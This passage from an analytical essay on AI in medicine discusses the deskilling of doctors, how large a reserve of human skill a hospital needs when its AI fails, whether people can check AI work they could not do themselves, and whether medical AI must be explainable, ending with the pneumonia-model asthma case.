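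*No Struggle, No Doctor* suggests that trainees commit to a diagnosis and a plan before they see the AI's, then argue about the differences. *Flight rules for clinical AI* would go further, perhaps restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, also discuss protecting some practice without AI, and contend that "accountability, not capability" should govern how AI enters medical training. On that view, an AI's ability to do a task well doesn't settle whether a trainee should hand it over.

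### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The psychologist James Reason observed that a machine that rarely fails gives people little practice at running things themselves (quoted in Macroresilience, *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, 2013). Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds an economic reason for the loss of skill. The better the machine, the less an organisation gains from paying to keep its people skilled. Their example is staff who review changes to important software with an automated checker, but the same model could describe radiologists who read scans alongside an AI.

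In the model, reviewers see noisy evidence about whether each case contains an error, so some sound cases look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. *Sensitivity*, or d-prime, measures how well the evidence separates flawed cases from sound ones. It is the difference in the average strength of the evidence between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a sensitivity of zero the reviewers are guessing, and at 4 they rarely confuse the two. They flag any case whose evidence passes a threshold, set in the illustration so that they wrongly flag 5% of sound cases.

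If the sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

d-prime² = basic evidence + staff skill + automated checker

Basic evidence is what people could spot without special training, and its value in the illustration is 0.25. The weakest of three checkers contributes 2.25 and the best contributes 16.

Additional evidence has diminishing returns, so training staff improves error detection most when the checker is out of service. Suppose that training raises staff skill from 1 unit to 2. By this formula, the share of errors detected rises from 30% to 44% if the checker is out of service, from 59% to 68% with the weakest checker running, and from 99.4% to 99.6% with the best checker running.

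Skill is also expensive to maintain, because it fades over time and staff who practise by doing the work manually are slower than the AI. A rational organisation spends on skill until any more would cost more than the harm it would prevent. With a better checker, skill prevents less harm on normal days but is worth just as much in an outage. The overall return on skill falls, so the organisation spends less on it. If the checker then fails, the staff have only the basic evidence and whatever skill they have left.

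Gan and Gan ran the calculation for three organisations that have each gone a long time without an outage and differ only in the quality of their checkers.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later, still without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
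| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the simulated organisation finds almost every error on a normal day and about one in five on the first day of an outage. People with no special training would find about one in eight. Detection recovers fairly quickly, but only because the organisation starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period.

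These figures are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the model's settings, such as a 15% loss of skill per period and a checker that is out of service 20% of the time, rather than estimating them from any real organisation. The direction of the effect also depends on assuming that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. In the model, this holds whenever reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound cases. The assumption could fail for a tool that helps experts more than novices, since improving such a tool would make expertise more valuable.

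The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill, and their organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses. Warning them about deskilling would therefore change nothing, because letting skills go is the cheapest policy on average. It also gives better results on average. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%.

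Someone who cares only about the average should therefore accept the weaker reserve, but there are good reasons to care about more than the average. Errors may be more common during an outage, since the same event can cause both, and a hospital may feel that it owes a minimum of care to the patients who arrive during one. Gan and Gan consider a rule that staff must always be able to find at least half of the errors alone. In their illustration, the rule raises the cost of errors and skill upkeep for the organisation with the best checker by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, which is still well below the 1.203 for an organisation with the middle checker.

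### How large a reserve has to be

Promising to retrain staff after a failure does not protect patients who arrive before the training is finished. Suppose a hospital needs 1 unit of skill to meet its standard, its staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to count. If the hospital starts with exactly 1 unit, it falls below the standard after one period, with 0.9 units, and has only 0.729 after three. To have 1 unit left after three periods of loss, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took five periods to count, it would have to start with about 1.52.

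These rates are again hypothetical, and the requirement can be lower. Trainees due to qualify during the outage count towards it. The calculation also leaves out skill that staff may regain by doing the work manually. But training a radiologist takes years, so a hospital that let the skill disappear entirely could not get it back during any ordinary emergency.

A hospital whose reviewers lack skill can also catch more flawed cases by having them flag cases more readily, at the expense of more false alarms. When the best checker in the illustration fails, the remaining sensitivity is about 0.86, meaning the average flawed case looks 0.86 standard deviations worse than the average sound one. To keep false alarms to 5% of sound cases, reviewers must set their threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound case, and they catch only 21.5% of flawed cases. If they accept false alarms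 on 20% of sound cases, the threshold drops to 0.84, just below the average flawed case, and they catch 50.6%.

Lowering the threshold does not make staff better at telling the cases apart, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Among 1,000 cases of which 50 contain an error, the lower threshold finds about 25 errors instead of 11 but raises about 190 false alarms instead of 48, or about ten more false alarms for each additional error found. This may be a good tradeoff for a few days where a follow-up scan can settle the doubt, but it would be a bad one in a court where defendants were jailed on suspicion.

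A hospital can find out how well its staff work without AI by switching it off and giving them cases with known answers, some with planted errors. The tests have to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would show whether staff were far below a demanding standard, but not whether their skill had declined from one period to the next.

### When a second AI or a pause works better

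Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if another checking system remains available or it can safely postpone its decisions. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, describes how the surgeon Nabil Chehade worried, as keyhole and robotic surgery spread, that younger surgeons would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. One surgeon's recollection can't show how often this happens, and some patients still need the older operation. But it is a reason not to assume that today's fallback skill will always be the one that matters. During the years that change took, somebody still had to be able to do the open operation.

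The need for professionals who can work without AI depends largely on how long a decision can wait. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, she says, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. People are useful when the process can't be stopped but there is time to think. A patient can usually wait a day for a repeat prescription, so the AI prescribing pilots in Utah could pause during an outage. A patient with a suspected brain bleed can't wait that long. A court could postpone a bail hearing, but the defendant may spend the delay in jail.

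A second AI kept as a backup doesn't lose skill while idle, and running it alongside the first can reveal trouble when the two start to disagree. But it must be good enough and must not fail for the same reasons as the first. In the Stockholm comparison of brain-scan software, the on-call doctors found far more bleeds than two of the three products did, so they would have been a much better backup than either. However, those doctors were reading scans without AI every day, and the comparison doesn't show how well doctors would do after ten years without that practice.

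It is harder to establish whether the two systems would fail together. Two products that run on the same hospital network may both stop in a cyberattack, and two models trained on similar scans may overlook the same faint bleeds. A hospital can partly deal with the first problem by running the backup on separate equipment, but the second requires testing the backup on cases the main system gets wrong. People can be caught in a shared failure too, since a radiologist's skill at reading scans is of little use if an attack also blocks access to them.

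### How often anyone would need the reserve

Gan and Gan note that an organisation's own records seldom show how often rare interruptions happen or how long they last, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of their effect. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. At a hospital doing 4,000 head scans a year, about four would fall within those hours. If bleeds were as common as in Stockholm, a bleed would turn up during an outage every five or six years. Software as good as Stockholm's best product would miss about 17 bleeds a year while working normally. For this task, short outages are a weak reason to keep radiologists in practice.

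But if a cyberattack disabled the software for three weeks, the same hospital would do about 230 scans without it, including about ten that showed bleeds. At the detection rates in Gan and Gan's illustration, staff with a weak reserve of skill would miss eight of the ten, while staff with a strong reserve would miss two or three. Their model also shows that skill matters more in long outages. A first unit of skill is worth nearly 80% more during an outage if outages tend to persist than if they come and go at random, even though the checker is out of service 20% of the time in both cases. The hospital could send its scans to radiologists elsewhere, unless the failure had also hit the other hospitals that use the same supplier.

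Cases that are unfamiliar to the AI are probably a more common problem than outages. They can arise, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears. Rare diseases are different, because AI may know them better than most doctors do. OpenAI's o3 model did far better than internal medicine physicians on published cases chosen for their difficulty. When a case is unfamiliar to the AI, a doctor can reason from anatomy or from how the patient looks, though an experienced doctor may also be out of their depth. A second AI with similar training could easily be wrong in the same way.

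Often nobody will know that the AI has met such a case. The software tested in Geneva failed to flag most chronic subdural haematomas. Professionals kept in reserve cannot help until somebody notices the failure, so a hospital also has to keep testing the AI on recent cases with known answers. Once the hospital knows about a weakness, it can send all cases of that kind to human readers from then on. This also gives the readers some practice, but only on difficult cases. Bainbridge warns that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

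### Who pays for the practice

If an AI makes fewer errors than doctors, patients whom doctors treat alone for practice get worse care on average. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors in 10%. A hospital that reserves 1,000 of its 10,000 cases a year for doctors to decide alone will make about 50 more errors a year. Today's patients would suffer those errors so that other people could get better care in some future outage. The hospital would struggle to justify this to a patient affected by one of the errors, particularly if nobody had told them that their case was reserved for practice.

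Much of the loss from practising without AI is avoidable, because a diagnosis can be made twice. Only one controller can steer a plant at a time, so an operator who practises by hand gives up whatever the machine would have done better. A resident, however, can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and before anybody acts on either. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the practice takes only time. Practising on old cases with known outcomes poses no risk to patients. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. It is less clear whether exercises can reproduce the variety of real work. People who know the AI will decide anyway may also stop trying, like Bainbridge's operators who just copied down numbers.

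Practice takes paid time, and the employer who pays for it may not get the benefit. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that gives up some output now so that its workers will have the skill to cope when AI fails. If workers never changed jobs, the firm would direct practice to the least skilled, such as trainees in a hospital, because they learn the most from each hour of it. When workers can move, they take some of the skill they acquire with them. That can discourage the firm from training them, but the chance to become skilled also attracts workers to the firm.

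Employers may also bear only part of the harm from errors. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the middle checker that pays for all of the harm keeps enough skill to find 50% of errors when the checker fails. If it pays for only 30% of the harm, that falls to 23%. Full liability would close this gap, but an organisation with the best checker would still keep only enough skill to find 21.5%, so guaranteeing a minimum requires a separate rule. Regulators already require recent practice from airline pilots and reactor operators. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the machine, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors staff must be able to find, rather than on hours worked.

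## The case for keeping judgement and checking skills only

Keeping people in practice takes time and money, so a profession may not want to do it for every skill. Under a middle position, professionals could stop practising some of what AI does better, so long as they can still decide what to aim for, recognise a bad result and step in. Margondai and colleagues defend a version of this, arguing that people should move from producing work to specifying and verifying it. They find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far.

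### What the AMA wants to keep

The American Medical Association has adopted something close to this view. According to an agenda from the Digital Medicine Society (2026), the two organisations met in May to name physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities". The result was the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which came out in August. The AMA writes that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and lists five responsibilities that should last:

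- Preserving trust through human connection, which covers empathy, communication and making decisions together with patients.
- Clinical judgement, meaning that physicians weigh evidence, competing risks and the patient's own goals, and answer for the result.
- Leading changes in medical practice, including decisions about which work stays with physicians and which can go to other staff, patients or technology.
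- Stewardship of technology, so that physicians evaluate it, decide where human oversight remains essential and intervene when it fails a patient.
- Advancing the profession, mainly by training the next generation.

These are responsibilities rather than skills, and a hospital couldn't tell from them whether its residents must still learn to read a head scan. The last one, which asks physicians to preserve the "independent clinical expertise" they need for judgement and oversight, may also undo much of what the AMA has conceded. If overseeing an AI's diagnosis requires the ability to make one, physicians can give up very little diagnostic work. The AMA's companion document, *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, points towards a narrower set of skills, with expertise concentrated where human interaction and judgement add most. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest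 in a role that AI cannot take over.

### Prediction and judgement

Economists offer a more exact way to divide the work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate two parts of any decision made under uncertainty. *Prediction* uses the available data to estimate how likely each possible state of the world is. *Judgement*, in their narrow sense, is the work of finding out how good or bad each action would be in each state. If *s* is the evidence, θ a possible state and *u* the payoff, then

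expected payoff of an action = sum over all θ of P(θ given *s*) × *u*(action, θ)

AI makes it easier to estimate how likely each outcome is, but somebody still has to decide how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, software can estimate the chance that a suspicious card payment is fraudulent. The bank must still work out how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

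In their medical example, a machine gives a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being there. The doctor can leave it alone or order an invasive examination. The examination is worth doing if leaving a cancer alone is more than twice as bad as examining a harmless mass. If a better machine put the chance of cancer at 5%, leaving a cancer alone would have to be more than 19 times as bad to justify the examination. The machine can calculate this threshold but can't determine whether the patient's situation meets it.

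In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better prediction makes judgement more valuable, unless judgement is too difficult. But that doesn't guarantee anyone's job. They ask whether a radiologist is the best person to judge what a biopsy is worth, or whether someone later in the process or a new kind of specialist should do it. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same three economists distinguish between kinds of judgement. Better tools always raise the value of being able to spot an opportunity to start or improve something, but they may not raise the value of being able to weigh payoffs. A doctor uses the first ability when she notices, unprompted, that a patient on nine drugs might do better on five.

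This division leaves out checking. A doctor might weigh the outcomes of a biopsy perfectly and still harm the patient if the machine's estimate of 33% should have been 3%. So under the middle position, people have to keep two skills, valuing outcomes and telling when a prediction is wrong.

### Why judgement needs practice too

The philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that judgement would stay intact if AI took over everything else. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire moral virtues much as they acquire a craft, through repeated practice, at first guided by someone who already has them. A soldier learns when force is justified, and how much, by making such decisions and living with the mistakes. If autonomous weapons make the decisions instead, soldiers lose that practice, and Vallor calls the result *moral deskilling*.

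A human veto doesn't solve the problem. Some weapons already gave their operators only a fraction of a second to use one, but Vallor thinks more time wouldn't be enough. Supervisors deserve the authority to override a decision only if they have practised making "decisions of the very same or a similar kind". Ethics textbooks can't supply this practice, and Vallor doubts that simulators have enough moral weight to supply it. The best option may be to automate only where human judgement is "consistently and gravely inadequate", and elsewhere to use AI to give soldiers better information or feedback on their own decisions.

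By the same reasoning, a doctor who has never had to decide with a family whether to stop treatment would be badly placed to overrule an AI that recommended carrying on. If AI starts proposing treatment goals as well as diagnoses, residents will need some conversations in which they work out the goals themselves. However, Vallor's case is philosophical and includes no measurements of anyone's moral skill before and after automation. Vallor accepts that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question.

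Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw on Vallor's work to ask how people should use systems whose workings they can't see. They think someone with good judgement can get to know such a system roughly as a handler gets to know an animal, and can learn the signs that the system is near its limits. They also treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and stress. In their view, a commander should leave an opaque system off by default and delegate only when they would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions were over. If judgement starts the day at 100, anyone who has delegated should end it close to 0, because having plenty left would mean they delegated too early.

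This would keep judgement in use, but it suits a hospital badly, because a doctor who is exhausted by evening is a danger to the next emergency patient. Wood and Rebera also make an exception for systems that clearly improve outcomes, so their default gives little guidance where AI outperforms doctors. They concede they have no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always hand over to AI first, though that matters less if the profession can manage without the skill.

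### Sorting a physician's skills

Whether doctors need to keep a skill depends on who would need it, when, and what would happen to the patient if they lacked it. The skill should stay widespread if many doctors could need it at short notice and nothing else would prevent serious harm. Only a few specialists need it if the task can wait for them or be sent to them. Doctors can stop maintaining a skill if there is a dependable substitute or an easy way to catch mistakes.

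| Skill | Who needs it, and when | If it is missing | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Any doctor who sees patients, at once if the patient is confused or frightened | The diagnosis starts from wrong or missing facts | All such doctors, though routine questionnaires can go |
| Physical examination | Any doctor at a bedside, within minutes if a patient collapses | The doctor misses an emergency | Basic examination in all; fine points, such as grading a heart murmur by ear, in a few |
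| Reading a head scan | Radiologists, urgently during an outage and regularly to test the software | Patients have no cover, and nobody can establish the right answers | A few specialists |
| Calculating a dose | Whoever prescribes or gives the drug, sometimes within seconds | The patient gets a dangerous dose, unless a chart or second calculator reveals the mistake | Let the arithmetic go; keep a sense of normal doses in all |
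| Discussing treatment goals | Any doctor with seriously ill patients, sometimes the same night | The patient gets treatment they would have refused | All such doctors |

Most of these skills have to be split before the test gives a clear answer. For example, a child who weighs 20 kg and needs paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram should get 300 mg. If a decimal point slips, the system might propose 3,000 mg. A doctor who hasn't multiplied anything in years can still reject that, because a normal single dose for an adult is 1,000 mg. But if the system doesn't reduce the dose of another drug for a patient with failing kidneys, the dose looks ordinary. To catch that error, the doctor needs to know that the kidneys clear this drug, rather than how to do the arithmetic.

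Doctors have reason to keep their history-taking skills, even though Google's AMIE system drew out patients' complaints better than doctors did in simulated consultations. Reading a written history doesn't reveal what was left out. If a patient didn't mention a blood thinner because nobody asked in words they understood, the history looks complete, and the only way to find the gap is to talk to the patient again. A doctor also has to take the history when a patient can't or won't use the system.

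Restricting a skill to a few people gives each of them more practice. A hospital that does 4,000 head scans a year might see about 180 bleeds, if bleeds are as common there as in Stockholm. Twelve readers would each see about 15 of them, while three readers would each see about 60. Three people can't cover every night of the year, so several hospitals would probably have to share a group of readers and send them scans electronically. The hospitals would also have to keep training successors.

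A list for qualified doctors is not a curriculum for students. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, sort each task according to what the individual learner can already do:

- *Substitute*: the AI does a task that the learner knows nothing about and can't yet verify.
- *Aid*: the AI supports a learner who keeps doing the thinking.
- *Complement*: the learner is already expert, and the AI extends what they can do.
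- *Non-negotiable*: the learner works with a human expert, either because the task takes relational, ethical or bodily judgement or because automating it would cost too much learning.

A task should move between these groups as the learner improves. Tsim and colleagues argue that much of what teachers call over-reliance is misclassification, as when a student uses a machine as a substitute on a task where it should have been an aid. However, their scheme requires learners to know how good they are. They cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had taken the history and done the examination. This is a good reason for supervisors to sort the tasks, at least at first.

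### Whether people can check work they could not do

The middle position fails if people can judge only work they could have done themselves. Vallor's remark about overrides is one form of this objection. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies it to law. Junior lawyers learn how contracts work by drafting them, reading precedents and making mistakes, so those who leave the drafting to AI will eventually be unable to evaluate its drafts.

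*HAIF* (2026), a framework for software teams that work with AI, assumes that reviewers needn't be able to produce the work themselves, because verifying it is usually easier. Its example is a developer who couldn't write the best possible sorting algorithm but can verify that one works. A reviewer can check a sorted list of 1,000 numbers by comparing each number with the next, which takes 999 comparisons, and confirming that no number has been lost or changed. Neither step requires knowing how the program sorted the list. Some medical checks are equally simple, such as comparing a prescription with the patient's list of allergies.

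Checking is much harder when the error is an omission, such as a bleed that the software didn't flag. A lawyer can object to an unfair clause on the page, but has to know what a complete contract looks like to notice a missing one. Delayed effects also make some checks harder, since a poor choice of drug for a chronic disease may do no visible harm for years.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) finds the same pattern in university mathematics. Overseeing AI takes little competence when there is an easy way to check its work, but a great deal when there isn't, which is also when its errors are hardest to see. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may struggle to validate an AI's proof that depends on it. The least competent students are also the worst at judging their own understanding, so they may not realise that they need to check. Tsim and colleagues cite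 research suggesting a similar problem among AI users generally, who get worse at detecting its errors as they rely on it more, but no less confident.

In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose how much to delegate to an AI, and they differ in how reliably they can verify its output. Access to AI improves the work of good checkers. A more capable AI can make the work of poor checkers worse, because it can lead them to delegate more than they can verify. A little training can also make work worse, because a worker whose checking improves slightly may switch from doing the work by hand to delegating it before they check well enough for the switch to improve their work. If real workers behave this way, a short course in reviewing AI could do more harm than no course, and an employer should test people's checking before letting them delegate.

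It may still be possible to teach checking directly. *Ascertaining Learning* says that students must develop the mathematical knowledge needed to validate proofs, but not that they can do so only by constructing proofs unaided. A hospital could give residents AI outputs with known answers and correct them after each one. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a resident who reviews 1,000 of them in ordinary work will meet about ten errors, and may never hear about the ones they missed. A training set of 1,000 cases in which one in five is wrong would contain 200 errors, with feedback on all of them. These should be errors the system has actually made, rather than ones a teacher has invented. Residents would then have to get used to how rare errors are in practice, or they might override the AI too often.

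For some tasks, though, a course in checking would also have to teach people to do the task. Anyone who can reliably find a missed bleed on an unflagged scan can read scans. For scans, the middle position spares specialists no training, though it does excuse other doctors from learning the skill. For doses, it spares people the arithmetic. For contracts, it may spare them the typing and the search for precedents, but they still need to know what a contract should contain. Simply working with AI doesn't seem to teach checking. In the Anthropic trial, the software engineers who had used an AI assistant did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. A fairer test of the middle position would teach one group of residents to do a task and another only to check it, for the same number of hours, and then ask both to review the same AI outputs.

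*HAIF* accepts that AI will surpass every available reviewer on some tasks, so nobody will be able to check its work. For those tasks it recommends automated tests and formal verification rather than "performative human review". The nearest medical equivalent is to validate the system against what later happened to patients. That requires people who can design a study and interpret its results, which is also a checking skill but a very different one from spotting a bleed.

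### If AI becomes better at judgement too

AI may also acquire the skills that the middle position reserves for people. The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos writes in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI* that AI can already obtain informed consent, express concern for patients and counsel them about end-of-life decisions. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor warns that machine expertise, "or the semblance of it", will look like a convenient replacement for human wisdom.

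The economists' division between prediction and judgement offers less protection here than it might seem to. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could supply the payoffs, because AI then had no way to work out what a person values. But an AI that talks to a patient for an hour can ask how they feel about pain, months in hospital or depending on their children, and then predict what they would choose, which would turn part of judgement into prediction.

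One reply is that some decisions belong to people for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a man with advanced cancer would refuse more chemotherapy. His doctors must still ask him, because it is his life and a correct guess isn't consent. This is convincing, but it shows only that the patient should decide, not that a doctor has to lead the conversation. Some patients may speak more freely to a machine.

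Accountability is a better reason to keep professionals involved. Wood and Rebera argue that an AI can take over the functions of a role but never the responsibility, which must pass to some person. Lantos worries that doctors could keep the responsibility while losing control over what happens. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. A hospital's managers can answer for choosing a system, testing it and withdrawing it when it fails, even if no doctor approves each decision.

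Vallor adds that moral skill is worth having for its own sake. It would be sad if nobody could make a beautiful object by hand, even if machines made all the ones we have, and Vallor thinks losing moral skill would be far worse. Many people would agree, but the argument doesn't establish how much others should sacrifice to prevent that loss. If an AI's treatment decisions saved more lives than doctors' did, letting doctors decide so that they could develop moral skill would mean more deaths, and few patients would agree to take that risk.

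That conflict doesn't arise for every decision. For example, doctors and patients at a hospital can look at the AI's predictions and decide together how many false alarms to accept for each bleed found. The software can then apply that figure to each scan.

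## Whether AI decisions must be explainable to those who delegate

A hospital can set the acceptable number of false alarms and let software apply that limit to every scan. The hospital then controls the goal, but its staff may not know how the software reaches its answers. People disagree about whether this is a proper way to delegate, partly because several parties delegate at once and want explanations for different purposes.

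A clinician who relies on an AI's diagnosis mostly wants to check it, for example by finding out whether the software took a patient's blood thinner into account. A hospital delegates when it buys a system and decides which cases to leave to it. The hospital has to choose between products and know where each is likely to fail, so a general explanation of what a model relies on is more useful to it than thousands of explanations of single decisions. Patients delegate too, often without knowing it. They may want to choose between treatments or contest a decision that went against them. Trainees and researchers may hope to learn medicine from a system that has found patterns they don't know.

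It also matters why a system is hard to understand. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a distinction from the researcher Jenna Burrell. A company may keep its formula secret, a user may lack the training to read it, or the model may be too complex for anybody to follow. Publishing the formula and training users can address the first two problems, but neither makes a network with millions of parameters much easier to understand.

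### Why a consultant should be able to answer questions

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist William Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program already gave very good advice, but Swartout also wanted it to answer the questions a doctor would ask a human consultant, such as whether it had considered some factor or how a finding had changed the result. In *XPLAIN* (1983), he argued that a consultant program must be able to show that its answers rest on sound medical principles.

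In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout objected that when a program translates its own steps into English, a doctor learns what it did, but not why that was reasonable. For instance, a program might report that it cut the dose of digitalis because the patient's potassium was low. Its output would leave out the reason, which is that low potassium makes digitalis more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. The programmer knew this when writing the rule, but the code doesn't contain it. The problem is worse with neural networks, because nobody wrote their rules, so there is no programmer's reason to recover.

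An opaque model's lack of reasons is most awkward when its output conflicts with a doctor's judgment. A radiologist who sees a bleed can ask a colleague who sees none to explain why, but when the conflicting reading comes from an opaque model, the radiologist can only decide which reading to trust. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists this among the ethical problems of opaque systems, along with the difficulty of spotting bias.

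Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on the results, and that experts are more inclined to reject advice from a system they can't understand. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better care than a more accurate one they ignore.

Doctors could make more correct decisions with a readable system than with a more accurate opaque one if they follow the readable one more often. In a hypothetical example, doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque system in 95% and a readable one in 92%. Doctors follow the opaque system 60% of the time and the readable one 90% of the time, and are no more likely to follow either system when it is right than when it is wrong. They would then be right in 91.0% of cases with the opaque system and 91.3% with the readable one.

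However, the readable system loses its advantage if doctors follow the opaque system in more than 63% of cases, which a hospital might achieve by showing them the opaque system's record. It also loses its advantage if the AI decides alone, since the results are then 95% for the opaque system and 92% for the readable one. The argument for readability is a good one for systems that advise doctors, but it gives no reason to prefer a readable system once a hospital has delegated the decision.

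### Readable models that give up little or no accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, finds that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age, test results and past diagnoses. She calls it a myth that models people can understand must be less accurate, which the argument so far has assumed.

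One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 items of information, and its formula is a trade secret. A model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

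The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Judges who don't know can't adjust correctly for an unusually serious or minor offence.

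Readable models can also help their developers. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Seeing what the models were doing exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both proposals are fairly modest, since a hospital could still use an opaque system that was more accurate. They would affect risk scores most and the reading of scans least. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability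 into those models too.

### The pneumonia model that favoured asthmatics

Both sides of the debate cite a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.) But the project also tested a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

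Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it might have sent those patients home.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same false lesson about asthma, although they couldn't see it. They could have fixed that fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatics. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so look like a low-risk group. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same lesson about asthma, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

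Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of the patients to build and test a model that was both readable and accurate. It works out the risk of death by adding up scores:

log-odds of death = baseline + a score for each factor + a score for certain pairs of factors

A doctor can look at each score as a graph. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only slightly more, about 0.02, on the same data. Like them, the model had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, probably for the same reason, and researchers on the original project had not recognised either of these two problems.

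The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from this case. The records show how all patients, not just the asthmatics, fared under the care they received. The system correctly predicts that asthmatics have a low risk of dying under ordinary care, but that prediction would be wrong if they were sent home. London concludes that a hospital should work out which judgements its data can support, test the system on those, and use it for nothing else. He adds that a readable model can make matters worse, because people are tempted to mistake a clear association for a cause.

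The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the original model was correct for actuarial uses, such as health insurance, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. Caruana and colleagues also warned against interpreting their graphs as showing cause and effect.

London is right about what the error was, but it is less clear how anyone following his advice would have found it. Ordinary validation would not have revealed it, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. The asthma pattern therefore made the predictions more accurate. A trial in which the system decided who went home would have exposed the fault, but asthmatics might have died. Careful thought about the data could in principle have been enough, but the researchers in the 1990s thought about it carefully, knew about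 asthma, and still didn't recognise the similar problems with chest pain and lung disease.

Being able to read the model also has limits. The asthma rule attracted attention because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a false pattern that sounded plausible might well have gone unnoticed. The data also can't supply the correct weight for asthma, since most of the patients with asthma had intensive care, so whoever repairs the model has to rely on medical judgement.

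The case is good evidence that somebody should inspect a model before a hospital uses it. But only the developers needed to understand this model, and they needed to do so only once, so the case doesn't show that every doctor needs an explanation of every patient's score.

### Tested results without a theory

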